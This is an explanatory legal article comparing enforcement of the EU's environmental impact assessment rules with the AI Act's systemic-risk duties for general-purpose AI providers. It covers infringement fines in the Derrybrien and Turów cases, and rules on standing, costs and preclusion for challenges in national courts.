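# Enforcing environmental impact assessment and the EU's systemic-risk rules for AI: courts, fines and who may bring a case

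## The two duties and the ways to enforce them

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a building or mining project's likely effects on its surroundings. A public authority must consider it before approving the project. The European Union (EU) passed its first directive on such assessments in 1985. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

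Environmental impact assessment law and the EU's systemic-risk rules for AI both require developers to study the dangers before going ahead. Residents and environmental groups can ask a national court to cancel a project's approval if the assessment is missing or poor. Under the AI rules, the main enforcer is the European Commission, the EU's executive, and outsiders have fewer ways to bring a case. Whether that makes the AI rules weaker depends on how each duty works and what an outsider can ask a court to do.

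### From project to development consent

The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), usually called the EIA Directive, contains the current rules. A "project" is construction work, an installation, or another intervention in the landscape, such as a quarry. The "developer" is whoever applies for permission, or the public authority that starts the project.

Projects listed in Annex I of the directive always need an assessment. They include oil refineries, nuclear power stations, motorways and farms with more than 3,000 places for production pigs. For projects in Annex II, such as wind farms, shopping centres, ski runs and theme parks, each member state decides whether an assessment is necessary. This is called screening, and the state may do it case by case, by setting thresholds, or both. In a case-by-case examination, the developer describes the project and its likely significant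 effects, and the authority normally has 90 days to decide. It must publish the main reasons for its decision either way. If the authority screens a project out, the directive requires no report or public consultation.

If the project needs an assessment, the developer prepares a report covering the project, its likely significant effects, the measures to avoid or reduce them, and the reasonable alternatives the developer studied, with a summary for non-specialists. The directive provides some protection against developers understating the damage from their own projects. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority must have access to enough expertise to examine it and must ask for more information where necessary. If the authority is also the developer, the state must separate the conflicting functions.

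The next step is to consult other public bodies with environmental or local responsibilities and the "public concerned", meaning people whom the decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Environmental NGOs that meet the requirements of national law automatically count as part of the public concerned. The public must have at least 30 days to comment on the report, while all options are still open. If the project is likely to have significant effects in a neighbouring member state, that state and its public can also take part.

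The authority then examines the report and the comments and writes a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects. It must do this before it can grant development consent, the decision that entitles the developer to go ahead. The consent must include the reasoned conclusion and any environmental conditions, along with monitoring measures where appropriate. The directive sets no level of damage above which the authority must refuse consent. The authority must take the results into account, but it may then approve a harmful project unless another law forbids it.

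States may exempt some projects, such as those that serve only defence or the response to civil emergencies. The procedure may soon change for certain projects. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that national governments had agreed a negotiating position on faster assessments. The plan includes single points of contact, more digital procedures and clearer timelines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* records that the European Parliament has since adopted its own position by 367 votes to 268. Parliament still has to negotiate the final text with the Council.

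### From training run to market

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out basic duties for every company that places one on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation, give information to downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on the model), have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies that release models under open-source licences are exempt from some of these duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

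The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, one chip would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand chips would take less than twelve days.

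A practical advantage of a computing-power threshold is that companies can tell in advance when they will cross it. Training takes considerable planning, and companies allocate the computing resources beforehand, according to *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 52* therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

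The disadvantage of a fixed number is that it becomes outdated. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing when it wrote its explanation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice on these duties assumed that the duties would apply to some 5 to 15 providers. In a 2025 statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. It was unchanged in the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026.

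A company whose model falls into this class, a systemic-risk provider, has four further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
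- to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

These phrases are broad, and most of the detail is in the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. A systemic-risk provider that does not sign the code still has all four duties, and must satisfy the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

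The safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets out a sequence similar to that of an environmental assessment. The company identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It bases this decision on risk tiers defined in advance, mostly in terms of what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess again. It sends its reasons and results to the AI Office in a Model Report. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death.

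The public has a much smaller role in this than in an EIA. The code mentions community consultations and interviews with lay people only as examples of how a company might gather information, and it has no counterpart to the 30 days for comments. Outside experts have a larger role, since signatories must normally give independent evaluators free access to a released model and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules on testing and disclosure.

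### A decision that exists for projects and not for models

The two systems differ most in who decides what happens after the assessment. A public authority must grant development consent before a project can go ahead, whereas a company can release a model without such consent once it has itself determined that the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has chosen and justified.

The AI Office also does not have to read the full assessment before a model is released. Under the code, a company should send the Model Report by the day of release, but it may send it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and has received an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The two-week notification comes early, but it is about whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class, and the company does not have to wait for an answer before release.

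This matters for enforcement because a court can annul, or cancel, an unlawful public decision. If a court annuls a development consent, the developer loses its legal entitlement to go ahead, and nobody has to prove that the project has harmed anyone. An AI model has no equivalent consent for a court to annul. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers and to restrict or withdraw models. A court could still review whatever the Commission later decides, but the Commission may make no formal decision for a long time. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice and says its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

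Signatories of the AI code must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and a company that skips it breaches its commitments from the first day. It is less clear how far the law covers development. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, but the duty in Article 55 extends to risks that stem from development. The two provisions are hard to reconcile for a model that a company is still testing in-house.

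### Who owes the duty, and which court hears the case

The EIA rules are in a directive, which member states must carry out through national law, so developers' obligations and the penalties for ignoring them come from national legislation. If a project goes ahead without a required assessment, the state is in breach of EU law, even if a local planning office was at fault. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly to companies. It covers providers anywhere in the world that place models on the EU market. The Commission therefore takes action against governments over environmental assessments and against companies over AI models.

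The cases also go to different courts. National courts handle most disputes that involve EU law, including challenges to development consents, which national authorities grant. National courts can annul a consent, but only the EU's own courts in Luxembourg can annul an act of the Commission or declare it invalid.

The General Court hears cases that companies, associations and individuals bring against EU institutions, either to annul a decision or to establish that an institution unlawfully failed to act. Because the AI Office is legally part of the Commission, a company that wants to contest an AI Office decision goes to this court. The Court of Justice is the higher court. It hears appeals from the General Court on points of law, as well as infringement proceedings, which the Commission brings against member states for breaking EU law.

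The Court of Justice also answers questions from national courts, and much of the law on environmental assessment comes from those answers. A national judge who is unsure what a piece of EU law means, or whether an EU act is valid, can pause the case and send the Court a question. This is called a preliminary reference. A judge might ask, for instance, whether widening an existing road counts as a "project". The Court answers the question of law, and the national judge applies the answer to the facts and decides the case. A court whose rulings cannot be appealed must normally refer such a question if the case depends on it. The parties can suggest a reference but cannot make one themselves, so a resident's question reaches the Court of Justice this way only if a national court refers it in a case it is already hearing.

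### Three meanings of standing

Standing is the right to bring a case. Third-party standing is that right when held by someone other than the regulator or the regulated party, such as a neighbour, an NGO, a competitor or a customer. People who argue about whether outsiders can enforce the AI Act often mean different things by "third-party standing".

A complaint right is a legal right to report an alleged breach to the enforcer. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a channel through which a downstream provider can complain to the Commission if it believes that the company behind its model has neglected its duties. The complaint goes to a regulator rather than a judge, so strictly speaking this right is not a form of standing. The right's value depends on what the regulator must do in response.

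Review of the enforcer is a court action against the regulator over what it decided or failed to do. For example, an NGO might ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision to drop an investigation of an AI company. Even a successful case does not settle whether the company broke the rules. The court sends the matter back to the Commission, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

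Direct action is a court case against the unlawful approval or the company in breach, as when residents ask a national court to annul the approval of a motorway whose environmental impact nobody assessed. Article 11 of the EIA Directive expressly provides for such challenges. An outsider taking direct action over an AI model has no approval to challenge and would have to sue the company.

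## Commission actions against states that skip environmental assessments

If a member state lets a project go ahead without a required environmental assessment, the European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against it under Articles 258 to 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Court of Justice can order the state to pay millions of euros, but normally only after the Commission has won a first case, the state has failed to comply with the judgment, and the Commission has sued again.

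### From complaint to penalty

The Commission looks for breaches itself and takes complaints from citizens, businesses and other groups. According to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*, a formal case opens with a letter of formal notice, which asks the government for information, usually within two months. If the Commission concludes that the state is breaking EU law, it can send a reasoned opinion, which explains the alleged breach and formally asks the state to comply, usually within another two months. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court under Article 258. Most cases end before reaching the Court.

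The Court's first judgment normally only establishes that the state broke the law. The state must then correct the breach, but it pays no penalty yet. As an exception, the Court can impose a penalty in its first judgment if a state fails to tell the Commission which national laws it has passed to carry out a directive. This exception does not cover a state that has the right laws but approves a quarry without an assessment.

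If the state does not carry out the judgment, the Commission can bring a second action under Article 260(2) and ask for financial penalties. It first sends another letter of formal notice, but this time it can go to court without a reasoned opinion. The Commission may be slow to send this letter. In March 2024 the Court ruled that Spain had failed to protect its waters from farm nitrates. The Commission sent its follow-up letter more than two years later, after Spain had fixed some of the problems (European Commission, *June infringements package*, 2026).

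### How much a state pays

The Court can order a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The lump sum is for the time the state has already spent in breach of the first judgment. The daily penalty is meant to make the state comply quickly, and it runs from the second judgment until the state does.

The Commission proposes the amounts, and the Court decides them. Under its policy, set out in *Sanciones financieras en los procedimientos de infracción* (2023), the Commission always asks for both kinds of payment. If the state complies while the second case is under way, the Commission continues the case to obtain the lump sum, so a government cannot count on avoiding payment by complying late.

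The Commission calculates its proposed daily penalty by multiplying four numbers:

daily penalty = flat rate × seriousness × duration × ability to pay

The flat rate is €3,560, according to the European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026). The seriousness score runs from 1 to 20 and depends on the importance of the rules and the effects of the breach. The duration score depends on how long the breach has lasted. The ability-to-pay factor depends on the country's GDP and ranges from 0.03 for Malta to 6.49 for Germany, with Ireland at 0.84 and Poland at 1.27. For a breach with a seriousness score of 5 and a duration score of 2, the Commission would propose about €29,900 a day for Ireland, €231,000 for Germany and €1,070 for Malta.

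The lump sum also grows daily, based on a lower flat rate of €1,190. Each country has a minimum lump sum, currently €2.792 million for Ireland. All the money goes into the EU budget, so residents who reported the breach or suffered from it receive none.

### The Derrybrien wind farm

The best-known case about a missing assessment took almost two decades. It concerned a 70-turbine wind farm built without a proper environmental impact assessment on a mountain at Derrybrien, in County Galway, Ireland. The owner was a subsidiary of the Electricity Supply Board (ESB), a state-controlled power company. Construction involved clearing large areas of forest and digging out peat up to 5.5 metres deep, according to the European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment* (2018).

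The hillside gave way during the excavation in October 2003. The landslide disturbed 450,000 tonnes of peat and sent 250,000 tonnes of material downhill, according to RTÉ's *ESB lodges planning application to decommission and remove 70-turbine Derrybrien wind farm*. The state fisheries agency found that about 50,000 fish had died along 18 kilometres of river.

Local people had raised concerns throughout the planning process. A report they gave the Commission in 2004 led it to press the case, according to Green News' *State fined €5 million over Derrybrien wind farm*. The Commission's file is numbered 2000/4384, so the Commission probably had questions about Irish assessments before the landslide.

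On 3 July 2008 the Court ruled against Ireland in case C-215/06. *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures*, by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, describes two breaches. The Derrybrien wind farm lacked an assessment, and Irish law let developers routinely obtain permission for projects they had already built without one. Ireland replaced this practice with a narrower procedure called substitute consent, in which the authorities assess an existing project and decide whether to approve it. But the wind farm's operator did not apply for substitute consent, and the authorities did not start the procedure themselves.

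The Commission brought its second action, case C-261/18, in April 2018, more than nine years after the first judgment. Ireland argued that the decision to use the new procedure belonged to local authorities, and that the government could not force the operator to apply. It also argued that the operator was entitled to rely on the wind farm's consents because the time limit for challenging them in national courts had expired.

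The Court rejected all of Ireland's arguments. A state cannot use its own legal arrangements as an excuse for breaking EU law, and every public body, including a local authority, must do what it can to remedy a missing assessment. Because Ireland controlled the operator, the operator itself had obligations under the directive. A private company would not have had these obligations, since a directive does not by itself impose duties on private firms. The expired time limit did not help Ireland either. One advantage of infringement proceedings is that the Commission can still act when it is too late for a resident to bring a challenge in a national court.

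The Commission had asked for a lump sum of €1,343.20 for each day since the 2008 judgment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Ireland* (2019). That came to about €5.57 million by the second judgment on 12 November 2019. The Commission had also asked for a daily penalty of €12,264. The Court set the lump sum at €5 million and the daily penalty at €15,000. It based the amounts on the seriousness and length of the breach and Ireland's ability to pay, according to its *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties* (2019). The Court had already fined Ireland €1.5 million in 2012 over Irish rules on environmental assessment, Green News reported.

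The operator applied for substitute consent in August 2020, nine months after the judgment. The planning board, An Bord Pleanála, carried out the long-delayed assessment and refused consent on 4 February 2022. It overruled its own inspector, who had recommended approval, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm’s 70 turbines*. The county council had not objected to approval. ESB paused the wind farm on 15 February, according to records of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2022). On 16 March, ESB (2022) announced that it would decommission the turbines.

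The daily penalty stopped on the date of the board's refusal, and the turbines stopped eleven days later. The Irish government had argued that the judgments required a retrospective assessment, and that enforcing the refusal was a separate matter for the county council. The Commission accepted in February 2023 that the board's decision was enough, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*.

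Ireland paid the daily penalty of €15,000 in roughly half-yearly instalments. The amounts below come from the department's statement and a minister's answer in the Oireachtas. The number of days is each amount divided by €15,000.

| Payment | Days | Amount |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lump sum | – | €5,000,000 |
| November 2019 to May 2020 | 183 | €2,745,000 |
| May 2020 to November 2020 | 183 | €2,745,000 |
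| November 2020 to May 2021 | 182 | €2,730,000 |
| May 2021 to November 2021 | 184 | €2,760,000 |
| November 2021 to 4 February 2022 | 83 | €1,245,000 |
| Total | 815 | €17,225,000 |

By December 2022 Ireland had paid €15.98 million, which was everything except the last instalment. The minister said the housing department had made all of those payments. The judgment was against Ireland, so the state had to pay, not the company that ran the turbines. ESB did lose its wind farm, but because of the planning board's refusal.

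The total seems too small to deter much. Spread over the 4,964 days between the first judgment and the refusal, it comes to about €3,470 a day, and Ireland paid nothing for the first eleven years. But the daily penalty seems to have worked. The operator had gone more than a decade without applying for substitute consent, then applied within a year of the penalty being imposed. If the Commission had gone back to court in 2010, the assessment might have come much sooner, although no penalty could have undone the landslide.

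The turbines were still there in July 2025. Galway County Council had ordered the operator in August 2024 to end the unauthorised use of the site, and the operator then applied to remove the turbines but leave their concrete foundations and about 17.5 kilometres of access tracks. Removal would take about two years. RTÉ reported that some people at a public event about the plans objected to losing a source of renewable electricity. The planning authority, Coimisiún Pleanála, was due to decide on the removal by 28 January 2026, according to its *Case reference*.

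### A faster penalty at the Turów mine

A member state can also sue another member state under Article 259, but it must take the matter to the Commission first. The Czech Republic did so in September 2020 over Turów, an open-cast lignite mine in Poland near the Czech border, because Poland had extended the mine's permit by six years without an environmental impact assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission issued a reasoned opinion in December that this breached the EIA Directive. The Czech government sued on 26 February 2021.

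It also asked for interim measures, temporary orders that apply until the Court decides the case. On 21 May the Court's Vice-President ordered Poland to stop mining at once (case C-121/21 R). Poland refused, saying that the mine and the power plant it supplied, which produced 7% of the country's electricity, were crucial for energy security, as Notes from Poland (2026) reported. On 20 September the Vice-President ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day until it obeyed.

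Poland's daily penalty came less than seven months after the Czech government sued, whereas Ireland's came more than eleven years after the Court first ruled against it. Poland's was also more than thirty times as high. Both differences arose because Poland was defying a direct order to stop. The Court never decided whether Poland had broken the law on assessments, because the two governments settled on 3 February 2022 and the Court closed the case. On the day of the settlement, one of the Court's Advocates General, who give it non-binding advice, had proposed that it rule against Poland over the missing assessment.

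Poland would not pay the penalty either, so the Commission deducted it from EU money due to Poland. The Commission recovered about €68.5 million, or €500,000 a day for 137 days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026). That is about four times what Ireland paid over Derrybrien, although Ireland's penalty ran for six times as many days.

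Poland sued to recover the money, arguing that the settlement had cancelled the penalty retroactively and that the Commission had no right to make the deductions. The General Court rejected this in May 2024, and Poland appealed. MLex (2025) reported that Advocate General Juliane Kokott sided with Poland in July 2025, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 22 January 2026. It held that a judge can lift a daily penalty for the future, but that neither a judge nor a settlement between the parties can cancel what a state already owes. Under Poland's argument, a state could have defied a court order for months and then avoided the accumulated penalty by settling with its neighbour.

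The case shows that the Court can act quickly and impose a large penalty, but the penalty did not stop the mining. It may have made Poland more willing to settle, though the underlying lawsuit also gave Poland a reason to do so. After the settlement, people living near the mine could not continue the case and seek a ruling on the missing assessment, because only the Commission and member states can bring infringement proceedings.

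### Why a complainant cannot make the Commission sue

Residents can ask the Commission to take their government to court, but they cannot make it do so. The leading case on this is Case 247/87, brought by Star Fruit, a Brussels company that imported and exported bananas. Star Fruit believed that France's restrictions on banana imports broke EU law. In April 1987 it asked the Commission to start proceedings against France and sought compensation for its losses. The Commission replied that it had received the letter and would take whatever measures were needed. In August the company sued the Commission for failing to act.

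According to the European Court of Justice's *Report for the Hearing delivered in Case 247/87* (1989), Star Fruit argued that the early steps against a state, including the reasoned opinion, were legal acts that the Commission took at the request of the person concerned. Star Fruit said that person should be able to go to court if the Commission failed to take them. The Commission and France replied that the treaty did not allow a private party to bring such an action.

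The Court agreed with them in *Star Fruit v Commission* and dismissed the case in February 1989 without considering whether France had broken the law. It held that the Commission has discretion over whether to bring infringement proceedings, so individuals have no right to demand that it take a particular position. It added that the steps Star Fruit wanted would have been directed at France. The company could not challenge them in court because they were not of "direct and individual concern" to it.

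The Derrybrien residents had the same problem. Their report helped start the case, but they had no legal means of making the Commission return to court during the nine years after the first judgment. A complaint against a state can supply the Commission with evidence and put some pressure on it, but it gives the complainant no control over the case.

A reasonable argument for this discretion is that the Commission cannot take every breach in 27 countries to court and can often get a state to comply without a lawsuit. In 2025 it opened 552 infringement procedures across all areas of EU law, closed 554 older cases and referred 71 cases to the Court, 20 of them with requests for fines, Eunews (2026) reported. The commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that talks before a formal procedure had succeeded 76% of the time. If every complainant could insist on a lawsuit, the Commission would have less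 time for the worst breaches.

The Commission's priorities may differ from those of people who live next to a project. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) promises faster enforcement in all policy areas, but with a particular focus on single market rules. A missing assessment for a local quarry is therefore unlikely to be a high priority.

The Commission still brings environmental cases, including some about access to the courts. In case C-137/14, it sued Germany over limits on legal challenges to environmental decisions. It has been pressing Austria since July 2014 to give environmental groups fuller rights to go to court. In June 2026 it sent Austria another reasoned opinion, but it had still not referred the case to the Court.

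### Unassessed peat cutting in Ireland

On 4 June 2026 the Commission decided to take Ireland to the Court of Justice again under the EIA Directive, this time over peat cutting without planning permission or an assessment. It had sent the letter of formal notice in July 2019 and the reasoned opinion in July 2020, almost six years before the referral. The problem dates back to at least 1999, when the Court found in case C-392/96 that Ireland had not properly written the original directive into national law. Ireland then changed its legislation but, according to the Commission, did not enforce it.

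After July 2020, Ireland took significant action to halt peat cutting by the state-owned company Bord na Móna, and restoration began on its sites, largely with EU money. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency also took action against private commercial sites larger than 50 hectares, and some operators stopped cutting. But the Commission found that significant cutting continued, especially on smaller sites, where local authorities were not enforcing the rules.

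The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026) reports that commercial operators without the required permits were exporting 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million. The Commission's case is against Ireland, not these operators. If the Commission wins, Ireland will have to stop the unlawful cutting or carry out the missing assessments. If Ireland does neither, the Commission must sue again before the Court can impose a fine.

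## Who may challenge a development consent in court

Residents who complain to the Commission about a missing assessment have no control over what it does next. If they challenge the development consent in a national court, they decide when to sue, which arguments to make and whether to appeal. But they must first show that they are entitled to bring the case, they usually have only weeks or a few months to start it, and they may have to pay the other side's costs if they lose.

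### The right to a review

The right to bring these cases comes from the Aarhus Convention, a United Nations treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, signed in 1998. The EU copied Article 9(2) of the Convention into its law on environmental assessment in 2003, and the text is now Article 11 of the EIA Directive. The EU became a party to the Convention in 2005.

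Article 11 gives the right to challenge a consent to the "public concerned", the same group that the authority must consult before it decides. European legal traditions differ on who may sue a public authority, so the article lets each state choose between two tests. The first requires a claimant to have a "sufficient interest" in the decision, for example because they live close to the site. The second, which Germany and Austria use, requires a claimant to argue that the decision impairs a right of their own. Each state defines what counts as a sufficient interest or an impaired right, but its definition must be consistent with the aim of "wide access to justice".

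An NGO that promotes environmental protection and meets the requirements of national law does not have to pass either test, because it automatically has a sufficient interest and rights that a decision can impair. For example, it can challenge the consent for a quarry without finding a member who lives nearby.

A claimant can challenge the "substantive or procedural legality" of a decision. They might argue on procedural grounds that the public had too little time to comment, or on substantive grounds that the authority approved a road through a protected habitat when nature conservation law forbade it. The court decides whether the approval was lawful, not whether the project is a good idea.

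States decide at what stage a challenge is possible and may require people to appeal to an administrative body before going to court. The procedure must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive". National governments have tested almost every one of these phrases, and the Court of Justice has usually read them in favour of claimants.

### Environmental groups

Swedish law allowed an environmental association to appeal against a development permit only if it had at least 2,000 members. Stockholm planned to move high-voltage cables into a tunnel nearly a kilometre long in Djurgården, a green area of the city, which required draining groundwater. A local environmental association appealed against the permit. Sweden's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the membership requirement was compatible with EU law, and whether an association could be denied a review because it had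 already taken part in the procedure that led to the permit.

In *Djurgården* (C-263/08), decided in October 2009, the Court ruled against Sweden on both points. Commenting on a project does not remove the right to challenge the decision in court, because the two rights are separate. A state may set a minimum membership to check that an association exists and is active, but not one so high that it defeats the purpose of wide access. Only two associations in Sweden had the required 2,000 members. The Swedish government suggested that local groups could ask one of them to appeal on their behalf. The Court was unconvinced, because a national organisation may have little interest in a small local project and could choose which cases reached a judge.

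Germany let environmental groups into court but restricted what they could argue. Trianel, a company owned by municipal utilities, wanted to build a coal-fired power station at Lünen, within eight kilometres of five protected nature areas. The German branch of Friends of the Earth challenged the approval. The regional court thought the group was probably right that the developer had not ruled out significant harm to those areas. But German law let an NGO rely only on rules that gave rights to individuals. A limit on air pollution could give neighbours a right because it protects their health, but a rule protecting a habitat serves the general public and gives no individual a right, so the group could not rely on it.

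In *Trianel* (C-115/09), decided in May 2011, the Court of Justice told the German court that a state could not stop NGOs from relying on rules that come from EU environmental law just because those rules protect only the general interest. Most environmental law protects the general interest, so the German restriction would have prevented NGOs from enforcing much of it. The Court also found the directive's sentences on NGOs precise enough for a group to rely on them directly, even if national law said otherwise. A state may still stop an NGO from relying on a purely national rule that protects only the general public.

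The German court annulled the power station's preliminary approval later that year, although the authorities issued new permits and the plant opened in 2013.

After these judgments, states can still exclude NGOs that do not have environmental protection as their purpose or cannot show that they are active. Sweden reduced its threshold to 100 members, or other evidence of public support, and Austria also requires 100 members. That number is not obviously too high, but a dozen neighbours who form an association to oppose one quarry would fail Austria's test. They would have to sue as individuals or persuade a larger group to take the case.

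Rules about an organisation's internal structure can exclude even large groups from court. Germany recognises only organisations that give full voting rights to anyone who supports their aims and wants to join. This excludes WWF Germany, which is a foundation and has no such members. In 2021 the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that the requirement broke the Convention. The committee cannot annul national laws, but its findings put pressure on governments to change them.

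An organisation without an environmental purpose has no special status. In case C-252/22, a Romanian law firm challenged official decisions on a landfill without claiming that the landfill affected it. The Court held in January 2024 that Romania could require such a claimant to show a private interest of its own.

### Individuals

A resident has a weaker position than an NGO, especially in a country that uses the test of impaired rights. In case C-137/14, the Commission challenged Germany because its courts would annul a consent at an individual's request only if the authority had violated that individual's own rights. The Court rejected this objection in October 2015 because Article 11 allows states to use the test of impaired rights. Germany could therefore apply the test to individuals both when they brought a case and when the court decided whether to annul the consent.

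Whether an individual can bring a challenge depends heavily on what counts as a personal right. In case C-535/18, people living near a planned motorway link in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia feared for their private drinking-water wells. The Court ruled in 2020 that people who lawfully use groundwater can rely on the EU rules against letting its condition deteriorate. A neighbour without a well might not be able to make the same argument, even if the same pollution reached the water under their house. If a project harms only wildlife, such as bats or orchids, an individual in Germany may have no case, whereas a recognised NGO can bring one.

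Article 11 still prevents a state from shutting neighbours out of court completely. Karoline Gruber owned land next to a planned retail park in Klagenfurt, Austria. The regional government had decided that the park needed no environmental assessment. Under Austrian law, neighbours could not challenge that screening decision, but it bound them when they later objected to the permit, so they could never argue in court that an assessment was necessary. The Court held in *Gruber* (C-570/13, 2015) that neighbours who belong to the public concerned must be able to challenge the screening decision, either directly or when they contest the consent.

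Being able to challenge screening decisions matters because screening exempts many projects from assessment early on. If a government could make these decisions immune from challenge, it could avoid both the assessment and any lawsuit over its absence.

### The cost of losing

Even a claimant with clear standing may be afraid to sue, because in much of Europe the losing side pays some or all of the winner's legal costs, which can be very high in England. The leading case concerned a cement works in Rugby, where the Environment Agency had approved a plan that included burning shredded tyres as fuel. David Edwards, a local resident, challenged the permit and lost. He withdrew during his appeal, and another resident, Lilian Pallikaropoulos, took it over. She lost in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, and faced a claim for £88,100 in costs.

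The UK Supreme Court asked how to decide when costs are "prohibitively expensive". The test could be what the particular claimant could afford or what an ordinary member of the public could afford.

In *Edwards* (C-260/11), decided in April 2013, the Court of Justice ruled that the costs must neither exceed the claimant's own resources nor appear objectively unreasonable. The second limit means that even a wealthy claimant does not have to accept an unlimited bill. National courts can also consider the claimant's chances of success, what is at stake for the claimant and the environment, how complex the law is and whether the claim is frivolous. The same standard applies on appeal. A claimant's decision to go ahead with the case does not prove that the costs were acceptable.

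The Supreme Court then ordered Pallikaropoulos to pay £25,000. That was a large reduction, but she learned the amount more than five years after losing. A test with so many factors gives little help to someone deciding whether to sue, and a fixed limit is more useful. In April 2013 England and Wales introduced standard limits on costs in environmental cases of £5,000 for individuals and £10,000 for organisations.

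The Court's rule limits what a claimant may have to pay, but it does not provide a lawyer or an expert on groundwater. Residents who want to contest a long technical report may still need to raise a lot of money, which is another reason NGOs are important in these cases.

### Arguments that nobody raised earlier

Preclusion stops people from making arguments in court that they did not raise during the administrative procedure. German law had a strict version. The authority displayed the plans for a month, and people then had two more weeks to object. Courts disregarded any objection a claimant had not made by that deadline.

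In C-137/14, the Commission also challenged Germany's preclusion rule, which barred claimants from raising objections in court that they had not raised during the administrative procedure. Germany argued that the rule gave developers legal certainty and made the procedure more efficient, since the authority could deal with all objections before it decided. The Court rejected this defence because Article 11 sets no limit on the arguments a claimant may use, and the rule prevented a full review of whether the decision was lawful. The Court said a state may still bar arguments that someone makes abusively or in bad faith, for instance after deliberately holding them back. Germany dropped preclusion for these cases in 2017 and adopted a rule against abusive arguments.

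A related Dutch rule barred anyone who had not commented on a draft decision from challenging the final decision in court, unless they could not reasonably be blamed for staying silent. In 2017 the municipality of Echt-Susteren approved new housing for 855 young sows. An individual and three NGOs, among them the animal welfare group Varkens in Nood ("Pigs in Distress"), went to court. None of them had commented on the draft, so their case depended on that exception.

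Dutch law required claimants to have taken part in the procedure leading to a decision before they could challenge it in court. In *Stichting Varkens in Nood* (C-826/18), decided in January 2021, the Court of Justice held that Article 9(2) of the Aarhus Convention did not allow this condition for NGOs that belong to the public concerned, even with an exception for those who could not reasonably be blamed for not taking part. The Court followed *Djurgården*, where it had treated participation and judicial review as separate rights. The Convention gives states more freedom over claimants who are not part of the public concerned, and over cases outside Article 9(2). The highest Dutch administrative court soon stopped applying the condition to people and groups with an interest in an environmental decision.

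The German ruling rests on an EU directive, which the EU can amend, but the Dutch ruling rests on an international treaty, which the EU cannot change on its own.

### The Commission's proposal to allow preclusion

Ten years after the judgment against Germany, the European Commission proposed letting states use preclusion. Under Article 6 of its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025), COM(2025) 984, states "may preclude arguments from being raised before a court of law" if nobody raised them during the administrative stage.

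The rule has two safeguards. The authority must have published the necessary information early enough that the argument was known, or could have been known, before it approved the project. The rule also applies "without prejudice to the right of access to justice".

Suppose a developer surveyed bats in the wrong season, and a resident notices this only after the authority approves the project. If the survey was available during the consultation, a court could refuse to consider the mistake, even if the mistake made the consent unlawful. If the authority published the survey only after the consultation, the resident could probably still raise the mistake. Article 6 does not specify who must have made the argument earlier. A state might let a claimant rely on an objection from any participant, or only on the claimant's own. The second rule would be much harsher on residents who had assumed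 an NGO was dealing with the matter.

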